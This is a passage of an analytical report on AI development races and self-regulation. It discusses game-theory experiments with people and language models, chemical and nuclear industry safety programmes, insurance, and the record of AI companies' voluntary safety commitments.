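Two safe companies earn more than two unsafe ones if *r* is above about 13 percent. But both playing Safe is an equilibrium only if *r* is at least 51.5 percent, because below that each company gains by switching to Unsafe. Both playing Unsafe remains an equilibrium until *r* reaches 92.1 percent, because a safe company would lose the race to an unsafe one. Between 51.5 and 92.1 percent, a company does best by matching what it expects its rival to do.

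These thresholds depend on companies never changing their conduct during the race. Fernández Domingos and Han also considered players who start with Safe or Unsafe and then copy their rival's last move. Always playing Safe is then not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels, because a rival can play Unsafe once, get half a step ahead and win with very little risk. At 10 and 60 percent, the only equilibria are aggressive. At 90 percent, the only equilibrium is to start with Safe and then copy the rival. Against an unsafe rival, a player who does this stays half a step behind and loses, but that is better than winning because the loser never risks a setback. This is a peculiarity of the game, since a company that loses a real AI race can still suffer from a disaster the winner causes.

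### How people played the race

From the second round on, people chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, 55.8 percent when it was 60 percent, and 56.4 percent when it was 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted, before collecting the data, that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60 percent, but they found no such difference. Most choices at 90 percent were unsafe, even though two companies that always play Unsafe at that risk earn an average of 6.8 each, compared with 59 if both always play Safe.

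The difference between the 10 percent treatment and the higher-risk treatments was statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not after adjusting for participants' characteristics and the course of the race. The treatments also ran in different months and drew different mixes of participants. About 69 percent of participants in the 10 percent treatment were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent treatment. Participants' appetite for risk, measured by a gambling task before the race, didn't predict how often they chose Unsafe.

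The rival's previous choice was a better predictor. Among players who had chosen Safe in the previous round and were about level with their rival, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 80 percent higher if the rival had chosen Unsafe in that round. In the analysis Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance, which allowed for some pairs being generally more careless than others, the odds were only about a third higher, and the difference was not quite statistically significant. Part of the apparent imitation may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

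The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less certain. If both companies had chosen Safe in the previous round, being one step behind was associated with about one-third higher odds of choosing Unsafe. This result was barely significant, and was no longer significant when the analysis left out each player's first move. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, being behind was associated with lower odds of choosing it again. Fernández Domingos and Han did not plan these analyses in advance, and they caution that their estimates don't establish that one move caused the next.

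The race provides some evidence on the fourth link, whether a careless company changes course when carelessness has worse consequences for it. Raising the risk of losing everything from 60 to 90 percent had no visible effect, whereas the students in Zurich reacted at once to the threat of punishment. One possible reason is that punishment came from other people after every round, while the setback in the race was a matter of chance that only winners faced, at the end. If so, developers may respond more to frequent criticism than to a large fine years later. But the two experiments differ in so many ways that this is only a guess.

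The evidence on the fifth link is better. People tended to become less careful after their rival had been careless, as conditional cooperators in public-goods games contribute less when others do. In the race, however, safety has no shared benefit, so a company that plays Unsafe is taking a private gamble to get ahead rather than free-riding on its rival's restraint.

### Language models in the same race

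Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the two-company race under the same rules as the human players. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 percent for its Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average at 54 percent, and Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

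The models also responded differently to the maximum risk. The table gives the percentage of unsafe choices, and the human figures again start from the second round.

| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0 | 80.1 | 69.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0 | 72.3 | 53.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8 | 70.8 | 62.6 |
| People | 64.0 | 55.8 | 56.4 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7 | 49.6 | 56.7 |
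| GPT-5-nano | 12.3 | 15.1 | 14.5 |

Claude Opus 5 reacted most strongly. It almost always chose Unsafe at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

A model that matches the human average may still play quite differently from people. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of each player's race into 11 common patterns. People used all 11, but GPT-5-nano followed one of three patterns 95 percent of the time, and Claude Opus 5 used only two. The best predictor of a person's next move was the rival's last move. For GPT-5-nano it was how far the company was ahead or behind, and for two of the Gemini models it was the maximum risk.

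Pham and colleagues told the models that their company's executive had one of six attitudes to risk, from very cautious to very bold. Changing the attitude from the most cautious to the boldest raised unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points. In people, measured attitudes to risk had almost no relation to play. A researcher could therefore get almost any rate of unsafe development from these models by changing one sentence in their instructions.

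It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is not one of the seven. It correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 22 percent about how a move would change the state of the race and 17 percent about expected payoffs. In some versions of the game, its choices also depended on which of two meaningless letters stood for Safe. The newer models may understand the game better, but their moves alone can't show whether they do.

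### Races with more than two companies

Pham and colleagues also ran small trials with three, four and five companies, using the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16.2 percent of the time with three companies, 26.8 percent with four and 21.9 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 83.7, 87 and 84 percent of the time. Han and colleagues' models predict that more competitors make unsafe development more likely, but in these trials the share of Unsafe choices did not rise steadily with the number of companies.

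This is a weak test of that prediction, because each figure comes from only 30 races and the payoffs change with the number of companies. The companies share a market worth 4 per round, and safety costs each of them 1. If all play Safe, each company earns 0.33 per round in a group of three, breaks even in a group of four, and loses 0.2 in a group of five. If all play Unsafe, each earns 1 more. Larger groups therefore have lower payoffs as well as more rivals, and the trials can't separate the two effects.

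When GPT-5-nano was given no instructions about risk, it chose Unsafe 19.7 percent of the time if it was leading or tied for the lead, and 33.1 percent if it was last. This fits the idea that companies take more risks when they fall behind. But when its instructions made it bolder, the leaders were more careless than the companies in last place. Pham and colleagues suggest that this is because careless companies move faster and so are more likely to be in the lead. The human experiment has the same problem, because a player's position there also depends on how carelessly they have played so far.

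### From participants to companies

Winning the race was worth £2 to the human players, and Fehr and Gächter's students earned $34 on average for about two hours. A frontier developer that slows down may give up billions of dollars. Higher stakes make free-riding more tempting, but they also make a disaster worse, so it is hard to say whether they would increase or reduce free-riding. They probably make punishment rarer, because a business that depends on an AI model would lose much more by abandoning it than a player loses by spending one token to express anger.

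Companies also decide differently from students. Executives answer to boards and investors, who may stop them from punishing a rival out of anger or matching its restraint out of fairness. But the few people who lead the frontier companies know each other, so personal feelings may still matter. Fehr and Gächter argue that anger could be stronger outside the laboratory because their instructions used neutral language, whereas people in real disputes call free-riders names. During the British miners' strike of 1984, for example, communities expelled strikebreakers from football teams and choirs.

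Language models are even less suitable as stand-ins for developers. They have nothing to lose in the race, and their play depends heavily on how the experimenter describes the game. The results apply mainly to the models tested, as with the four-agent game in Balabanova and colleagues' study of the media.

None of these experiments includes backlash by outsiders. In the public-goods games, the people who punish belong to the group and lose money when someone free-rides, whereas a customer may get a better product from a careless developer and feel no anger. Neither race experiment allows punishment. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest adding monitoring, liability or a coordinated slowdown in future experiments.

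The payoffs in their two-strategy table imply how large a fine would make Safe the better choice whatever the rival does. If regulators fined every company that always plays Unsafe, whether or not it won, the fine would have to exceed 1.4 at a maximum risk of 90 percent, 21.8 at 60 percent and 55.8 at 10 percent. The fine would therefore have to exceed half the prize when carelessness is unlikely to hurt the careless company itself.

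Unless the maximum risk is above 92.1 percent, a collective fine on both companies would deter only a company whose rival is safe, as in the earlier two-developer example. The individual fines above are only just large enough to make safety more profitable. The people who kept choosing Unsafe at a 90 percent risk may not have noticed when a fine reached that level.

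## Evidence from chemicals, nuclear power and other industries

The players in these experiments risked a few pounds or dollars. Chemical and nuclear companies have faced a similar problem with far more at stake. An accident at one company can damage all the others, and both industries set up programmes to police themselves. Researchers have studied which companies took part and whether they became safer.

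### How one company's accident hurts the others

In December 1984, poisonous gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The disaster damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished between companies.

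In other industries too, one company's failure can hurt its rivals. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) cites research on product recalls from the 1980s. When one drug company recalled a product, the shares of 50 rivals fell by about 1 percent. When Ford or Chrysler recalled faulty cars, General Motors lost more than the company that had made them. Governments can also make a whole industry pay for damage that only some firms caused. US officials could not work out which firms had filled the country's toxic waste dumps, so they charged all chemical producers a fee to clean them up.

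Barnett and King measured how far the financial damage from chemical accidents between 1980 and 2000 spread across firms. They selected 92 accidents from newspaper reports of fires, explosions and leaks. Each had injured or killed someone and did not coincide with other important news about the company. They excluded Bhopal because it was so extreme. For each of 735 firms with chemical operations, they compared the share price over the five days after an accident with the price predicted from its usual relation to the stock market. A price below the prediction suggests that investors expect lost sales, lawsuits or stricter rules.

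After an average accident, which injured three or four employees, the chemical firm responsible lost about 1.4 percent of its value. It lost another 2.6 percent if an employee died. Before the Bhopal disaster, other firms making the same kind of chemicals lost about 0.3 percent. In the five years after Bhopal, they lost about 1.1 percent, almost as much as the firm at fault. If one of six equally valuable companies had an accident in those years, it would bear only about a fifth of the group's total loss.

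In the late 1980s, backlash against chemical companies largely hurt the whole industry, not just the firms at fault. This gave careful firms a strong reason to want careless ones to improve, but no way to make them improve.

### Which companies joined Responsible Care

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US chemical trade association, launched the Responsible Care programme in October 1989. All of its roughly 180 members had to take part. They agreed to ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices covering pollution, plant safety, transport and relations with neighbours.

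The codes required companies to have certain procedures but set no targets. For example, one code required companies to keep reducing waste, and King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and during the 1990s the association expelled nobody for failing to follow the codes.

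King and Lenox compared members with non-members using the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of the chemicals that US factories release. Their data cover 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and rated it as dirtier or cleaner than predicted.

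Only 130 of the firms took part in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they owned about a third of the plants. Members tended to be larger, more dependent on chemicals and better known than non-members. King and Lenox measured how well known a firm was by asking business students whether they recognised its name. These firms had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation, so a company like DuPont might gain enough from repairing it to join even if others free-rode.

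Members also tended to pollute more than comparable non-members, and to work in more polluting lines of business. One possible reason is that heavy polluters had more to learn from the programme. Another is that membership protected them. After an accident, a member could argue in court that it had followed accepted industry practice, and outsiders who saw only the membership list could not tell it from a cleaner firm. Economists use the term adverse selection when a scheme attracts the participants its organisers least want.

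The public may learn equally little from an AI company's signature on a safety pledge. If no one checks what companies do after they sign, those with the most to hide have the most to gain from signing.

### Members did not become cleaner faster

King and Lenox found no sign that Responsible Care made its members reduce pollution faster. Members improved slightly more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 points a year on a scale where the typical spread between firms is 0.8. The gap was statistically significant when they compared firms with each other, but not when they compared each firm with its own record, partly because few firms joined or left during the period. The evidence that the programme didn't help is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did harm.

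The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, did fall by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but by only about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped more by drawing critics' attention to companies outside it than by changing those inside. If they are right, a voluntary agreement can expose holdouts to individual sanctions even when it does little to restrain its members.

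Another possible explanation is that members reported their emissions more fully, which would make them look dirtier at the start. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle, in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), that the industry had become cleaner mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. Both would have affected every company, with or without the programme.

Later research over a longer period does not improve the programme's record on pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and used statistical methods designed to separate the effect of joining from differences between firms that join and firms that don't. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cite these findings and King and Lenox's as evidence that voluntary programmes can be counterproductive.

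Self-regulation may work better for accidents than for toxic emissions. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, by the same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, covers accidents that killed at least one worker or put three in hospital. Other researchers cite their work on accidents among the studies in which self-regulation helped. This would make sense, because an explosion destroys a company's own plant and hurts its own staff, so the company has reason to follow advice on preventing one even if nobody enforces it, whereas toxic emissions mostly hurt other people. In AI, a programme without penalties might likewise spread methods for preventing crashes or data leaks, but do little to make models less useful to criminals.

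### How the programme reduced backlash anyway

Although members did not become cleaner any faster than non-members, Responsible Care seems to have protected the industry. Barnett and King found that after the programme began, an average accident had a negligible effect on other firms' share prices. The change came from accidents at member companies. Before 1990, an accident at a member of the trade association lowered other firms' share prices by about 0.8 percentage points more than an accident at a non-member. That difference disappeared once the programme was running.

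Non-members' share prices benefited as much as members' did, so members were paying for a public good. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* (Lenox, 2006) uses ten years of data from the chemical industry and suggests that firms took part to keep a generally beneficial programme going, not because they gained anything that non-members didn't. This resembles the coalition models, in which enough firms keep contributing because they expect the effort to collapse if they stop.

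The programme is some of the best evidence that partial cooperation can last for years among real companies. But the companies may have cooperated mostly on public relations. Barnett and King think the programme worked by improving communication. Members gave thousands of plant tours, the association spent millions on advertising, and large companies helped small ones respond quickly when something went wrong. A city manager who had toured an Exxon plant said he no longer had the same fears.

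Barnett and King did not measure how much members communicated, so this explanation is partly a guess. They did check whether investors were simply forgetting Bhopal, and found that the time since the disaster had no significant effect. But Bhopal and the start of the programme each happened only once, and other things changed at about the same time. For example, companies began reporting their toxic emissions in 1987, so investors may have learned less from each new accident. Their statistical models also explain only 1 to 2 percent of the variation in share prices, though this is not unusual for prices over a few days.

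If Barnett and King are right, the programme weakened the link between conduct and backlash. The public became calmer even though members' pollution was falling no faster than non-members'. AI companies could calm the public in the same way with joint statements, open days and a well-prepared response to incidents. This would spare careful developers some undeserved blame but also reduce the pressure on careless ones.

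### Why the nuclear operators did better

In 1979, a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Barnett and King report that by 2008 regulators had still not approved another new nuclear plant in the United States. After the accident, nuclear power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its founding chairman said of the companies licensed to run reactors, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee".

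The institute inspects and rates plants, and the ratings affect what operators pay for insurance. Joseph Rees studied it in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* and, as King and Lenox summarise him, found it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. He and they point to several differences from Responsible Care:

- Even fewer companies were involved.
- Government regulation limited competition between them, so an operator that spent more on safety didn't lose customers to one that spent less.
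- The institute examined the plants, whereas chemical companies graded themselves.
- The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, could punish an operator that ignored the institute. Rees called it a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

The institute has seldom needed to involve the regulator. King and Lenox, writing about 20 years after the institute began, count two occasions on which it gave the commission its own assessment of a plant. The commission then did its own inspection, and in one case ordered a shutdown. Presumably this made other operators take the institute's private criticism more seriously.

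This division of work also reduces second-order free-riding. Operators paid for inspectors and the government carried out the punishment, so operators did not have to boycott or denounce a careless colleague. Doing so would have been unpleasant and might have broken antitrust law.

The evidence that the institute made plants safer is weaker than the evidence that Responsible Care did not reduce pollution. Rees studied a single industry in depth and had no comparable reactors outside the institute. The commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, which may explain some of the improvement. And because the chemical and nuclear industries differ in so many ways, nobody can tell which difference mattered most. King and Lenox offer only a hypothesis, that self-regulation needs penalties and that "informed outsiders" should impose them. Such outsiders could be officials, independent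 auditors, or journalists and campaigners with good data.

### Voluntary programmes with a threat behind them

*Policing pollution*, a report summarised by the Australian Institute of Criminology, reached a similar view of Responsible Care in the early 1990s. It argued that most firms may comply voluntarily only if someone forces the code on the free-riding minority, which is how conditional cooperators would behave.

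Governments differ in how much pressure they can put on companies. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) explain that regulators in Japan and Europe can threaten stricter rules to get companies to join voluntary programmes. Mexico's Clean Industry Program instead offers a reward, in effect letting companies certified as clean delay inspections and possible fines. US chemical companies had no such bargain with their government, although their trade association hoped to avoid new rules.

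It is harder to establish whether a stronger threat leads to less pollution. Vidovic and colleagues report that some authors find voluntary programmes quite effective and others find them useless. Maxwell and colleagues' data on toxic releases support the idea that the threat matters, but the most vivid evidence is still the comparison between nuclear power and chemicals, which covers only two cases.

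Responsible Care changed when criticism grew. In 1998, industry leaders publicly admitted that its performance had been disappointing. By 2002, according to the Duke Chronicle, the association had replaced the original codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* reports that all participants needed independent certification from 2005. Barnett and King report that new leaders also disciplined some members.

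Research by King and Lenox had helped to bring this about, according to a government report that King cites in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. So backlash can improve a weak agreement as well as the conduct of a single company. But the industry's leaders took nine years to admit the problem, and compulsory certification took about 16. The critics also needed years of public emissions data to show that the programme wasn't working.

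### When the victims are not customers

The finance professor Jonathan Karpoff and his co-authors have found that investors penalize companies heavily for harming customers but only lightly for harming outsiders. A customer who feels cheated can leave or demand a lower price, which reduces the company's future profits. People who live downstream from a factory usually buy nothing from it, so they cannot put the same pressure on it and have to rely on courts, officials or other people's sympathy.

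AI can harm both customers and third parties. A company may switch to another developer if a model gives its accountants wrong figures, but it has little reason to switch if criminals use the same model to attack a hospital. Askell and colleagues give the example of facial recognition, which governments could use to suppress political speech. Safeguards might cost a developer more than it would gain from them, so Microsoft asked for regulation requiring all companies to invest in them.

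The chemical accidents suggest roughly how much market losses alone might deter a developer. A fall of 1.4 percent would cost a company worth $500 billion about $7 billion. But skipping a precaution only makes an accident more likely. If it raises the chance by 1 percentage point, the expected loss is $70 million, and the developer still gains if the precaution would have cost more. Barnett and King also found that large companies lost a much smaller share of their value than small ones, so the percentage would probably be lower for a company as large as Google. The prospect of market losses may be enough to persuade a developer to take cheap precautions, but not to hold back a major model.

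### Insurance as a way to discipline developers

Insurance could make developers pay for risks to outsiders before an accident happens. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance is particularly suited to catastrophes that hurt people other than customers, because markets put too little pressure on companies to prevent them. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though he says it did not fund the research.

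One problem he hopes to correct is that a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose that a safety test costs $50 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $20 billion accident by half a percentage point. The test prevents an average of $100 million of damage a year. But a developer with $5 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so the test saves it an average of only $25 million a year, and it will skip the test. An insurer that had promised to cover the full $20 billion would charge the developer about $100 million a year more for skipping the test, so running it would be cheaper.

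This works only if the insurer can see whether the developer runs the test. If it can't, the premium is the same either way, and the developer has even less reason to be careful because the insurer will pay for the damage. Insurers try to limit this problem, which economists call moral hazard, by inspecting clients, leaving them to pay part of each loss, and refusing claims from those who broke the terms. Trout acknowledges that insurers have often failed at this. Some have charged too little to win market share, or encouraged clients to tick boxes or hide information.

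His free-rider argument is that safety research by one company helps its rivals, so each company does too little of it. An AI accident comparable to Three Mile Island would also damage the whole industry's reputation, and each developer ignores the part of that damage that would fall on others. An insurer that covered all the main developers would have to pay for an accident at any of them, so it would gain from research that made them all safer and could fund that research from their premiums.

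Trout prefers a single specialised insurer for a few major developers, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its customers. If six developers owned equal shares, each would bear a sixth of any payout and would want the other five to accept strict inspections. He doubts such an insurer would form by itself, and proposes that governments make insurance against catastrophic risks compulsory. The law would also forbid a developer from using an insurer that it alone owns, because the developer would then be insuring itself.

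A mutual would charge developers for some of the shared damage, but the companies it is supposed to discipline would own it. They might all prefer low premiums and gentle inspections, much as the chemical companies preferred to grade themselves. Insurers also have no history of AI catastrophes to base premiums on, and Trout treats pricing as one of the main objections to his plan. Premiums based on guesswork could still reward visible precautions, but they might penalize an honest developer that reports more problems than its rivals. Insurance also wouldn't cover damage above the policy's limit, and the worst AI disasters would exceed that limit.

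### How frontier AI compares

| Condition | US chemicals, 1990s | US nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few firms | About 1,500, with up to 160 in the programme | Yes | Yes |
| Limited competition | No | Yes | No |
| Visible conduct | Emissions public, safety practices self-reported | Institute inspects plants | Some incidents public, testing mostly hidden |
| Credible regulator | For pollution laws, but not for the codes | Yes, with power to close plants | Limited so far |
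| Penalties for laggards | No expulsions | Higher insurance costs, exposure to the regulator | No common system |
| No foreign rivals | No | Largely | No |

AI most resembles nuclear power in having few leading companies, which makes an agreement easier to sustain. But nuclear operators had little to gain by getting ahead of each other, while AI developers depend on new models for much of their revenue. An AI inspection body would therefore have to overcome a stronger temptation to cut corners on safety than the nuclear institute did.

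Visibility is a more serious problem than the table suggests. King and Lenox could not have shown that Responsible Care was failing without a law that forced companies to report their emissions every year, in pounds. They thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. AI safety has no unit comparable to pounds of emissions. Governments could require developers to report incidents and test results, but a developer that tests less would find fewer problems to report, and might look safer than one that tests thoroughly.

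The nuclear regulator could credibly threaten to close a plant because doing so would not cut off the country's electricity. A government that ordered a leading AI company to withdraw its main model would disrupt every business that relied on the model. Blocking a new model before customers depended on it would be easier, but inspectors would have to know about the model before its release, as the nuclear institute knows about conditions inside a plant.

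Expulsion is a weak penalty if the expelled company keeps the benefits of membership. Non-members of Responsible Care had the same protection from other firms' accidents as members did, so a company that left would have lost little of it. Compulsory insurance would make expulsion a stronger penalty if developers could not sell their models without cover. An agreement could also reserve something valuable for members, such as shared security information, although withholding it from outsiders might make everyone less safe.

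Foreign competition distinguishes AI most clearly from US nuclear power. A household in Ohio cannot buy electricity from a carelessly run reactor overseas, but a business in Ohio can download a Chinese AI model. The chemical industry also had foreign rivals, and it responded by spreading its Responsible Care safety programme abroad. By 2000, chemical industries in 45 countries had adopted versions of it, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. That gives some hope that foreign AI companies will join a common scheme, but the chemical programme was cheap to join and had few penalties. An agreement that delayed valuable models would cost companies much more.

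Foreign developers can also damage the reputation of domestic ones. The Bhopal accident happened in India, though at a US company's plant, and it turned Americans against chemical plants in their own country. If a Chinese AI system caused a disaster, careful US developers might suffer a similar backlash. They would then have reason to help foreign rivals with safety, even if those rivals had never practised restraint.

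## The record of AI developers' voluntary safety commitments

AI developers began making safety promises to governments in 2023. Like chemical companies in the early years of Responsible Care, they have mostly judged their own compliance. Several have since broken or rewritten their promises, which provides some evidence of how long companies keep cooperating when others don't.

### Who signed and who stayed out

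*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines eight commitments that 16 companies made to the US government. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The commitments include testing models for dangerous abilities before release, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and reporting publicly on what the models can do. They were meant to last until regulation covered the same issues. The White House set no penalties and created no system for monitoring compliance.

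At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers also promised to publish safety frameworks that describe which risks they would consider intolerable and what they will do if a model comes close to posing them.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a different kind of commitment because it has a law behind it. The AI Act imposes duties on companies that develop general-purpose models, whether or not they sign the code, and signing gives them a way to show that they comply.

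The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists where nine leading companies stood in June 2026. The last column gives the Institute's overall safety grade.

| Company | Seoul commitments | Safety framework | EU code | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Published | Signed | C+ |
| OpenAI | Signed | Published | Signed | C |
| Google DeepMind | Signed | Published | Signed | C |
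| Meta | Signed | Published | Declined | D+ |
| Z.ai | Signed | None | No public position | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not signed | None | No public position | D− |
| xAI | Signed | Published | Safety chapter only | F |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | None | No public position | F |
| Mistral | Signed | None | Signed | F |

Two of the seven Seoul signatories, Z.ai and Mistral, had not published the framework they promised. Signing an agreement is a poor guide to how careful a company is. Mistral signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU code but received the lowest score, while Meta refused to sign the EU code and came fourth.

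A developer's refusal to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is also a poor guide to its conduct on safety. Meta argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. That may be an excuse, but Meta has published a safety framework and still has to obey the Act. xAI rejected the chapters on transparency and copyright but signed the one on safety, so its safety commitments under the code are the same as those of a full signatory. Companies that don't sign face a mild individual sanction. The European Commission has said they can expect more requests for information, because its officials will know less about how they comply.

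DeepSeek and Alibaba signed neither agreement, but they did sign a Chinese set of safety commitments. The Future of Life Institute cautions that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary promises partly because their government steers them through binding rules, technical standards and even draft laws.

### How companies scored on the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company lets only the relevant staff access its model weights. Two of the researchers independently answered every question for all 16 companies, using only what each company had published about itself by the end of 2024. They disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 answers, which the whole team settled by discussion.

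The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13 percent.

Companies tended to do best on the promises that were easiest to keep. All 16 reported what their models can do, which also helps promote them. Fourteen got full marks for watermarking AI-generated sound and images, but many of them didn't make models that produce either. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 scored zero and the average was 17 percent. (The paper's results section gives 22.9 percent, but with 11 zeros and no full marks the average can't be that high.) Some companies probably protect their weights better than their scores suggest, because they may withhold security details that could help thieves.

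The companies also promised to share information about dangers. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that gave a US government institute access to their models for testing. The largest developers share information with each other through an industry association called the Frontier Model Forum. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) notes that very few details of this arrangement are public. The Forum announced in February 2026 that members had shared information, but did not say which members or what kind of information. A member could therefore learn from the others' reports without contributing any, and outsiders would not know.

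Companies that signed in the first round scored 69 percent on average, while those in the second round scored less than 45 percent. In Responsible Care, by contrast, members polluted more than comparable non-members. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were a better fit for the first group's business practices. If so, the high scores reflect which companies signed early rather than any effect of signing.

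The study can't show whether the commitments changed how companies behaved. Unlike King and Lenox's study of chemical companies, it has no scores from before the commitments and none for companies that never signed. A score of zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and the companies had promised to publish such evidence for just one of the eight commitments.

The scoring was also generous in places. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step because the commitments were too vague for them to judge how much was enough. They recommend that signatories of future agreements report publicly on what they did, for instance after six months, and specify which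 actions they would not have taken without the agreement.

### A scorecard designed to create pressure

The Future of Life Institute uses a wider range of evidence for its index, including news reports and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Each expert decided how to weight the 37 indicators, and the Institute averaged their grades. Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4. OpenAI scored 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, although the Institute calls its grade a C+ once in the text.

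The index shows more clearly than the White House scores what is missing from the companies' promises. OpenAI's leaders can overrule the group that advises them on safety. xAI has set numerical limits for some risks but no procedure that connects crossing a limit to a decision about release. OpenAI told the Institute that no written policy required it to notify any outside body of serious incidents, although it had signed the EU code, which requires signatories to report them within 2 to 15 days.

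The Institute acknowledges that it can't easily tell poor safety from poor disclosure and has to assume official reports are truthful. It also keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed. The grades are opinions about quality, and a different panel might have given higher ones. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its experts share its concerns.

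Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, which customers can download and fit with their own safeguards. That is a reasonable objection to some of the indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published the framework it promised in Seoul. According to the Institute, Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI. So although Mistral signed the commitments, it may be a holdout that doubts the danger rather than a cooperator.

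The Institute says it wants to create reputational pressure. It names individual companies, so any damage falls mainly on those with low grades.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards that its most dangerous models need. If another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements", OpenAI writes. Before doing so, it would

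- confirm that the risks had actually changed,
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly,
- assess that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and
- keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework still appears to be current. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, but on 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still directed readers to the 2025 version.

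Fortune (2025) reports that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it, but there is a sensible argument for it for at least some risks. If a rival has released a model that helps anyone build a weapon, criminals will use that one, and a similar model from OpenAI adds little danger with or without safeguards. This argument is weaker for accidents. In the earlier example with a 20 percent risk from each careless developer, a second careless developer lowers the chance of avoiding disaster from 80 to 64 percent. That is a drop of 16 percentage points, compared with 20 if everyone else were careful. A careless rival is therefore a good reason to relax some safeguards against misuse, but not precautions against accidents.

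It is also unclear when a rival's safeguards stop being comparable. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's framework covers much smaller disasters, those that cause more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but the Institute's experts consider its limits effectively non-binding. OpenAI would have to judge xAI's actual practices, which it can't see much better than anyone else. If OpenAI trusted the experts' opinion, it could argue that the condition for relaxing its own rules had already been met.

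In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate. In *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that the world could end up less safe if a careful developer stopped while less careful ones continued.

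On this account, Anthropic's restraint depends on how close its rivals are, whereas OpenAI's depends on how carefully they behave. Even a careful rival could release Anthropic from a pause if it were only a few weeks behind. The new policy therefore calls for a pause mainly when Anthropic would lose little by pausing. It also offers little protection in a close race, which is when models such as the one in *Racing to the Precipice* predict the most danger.

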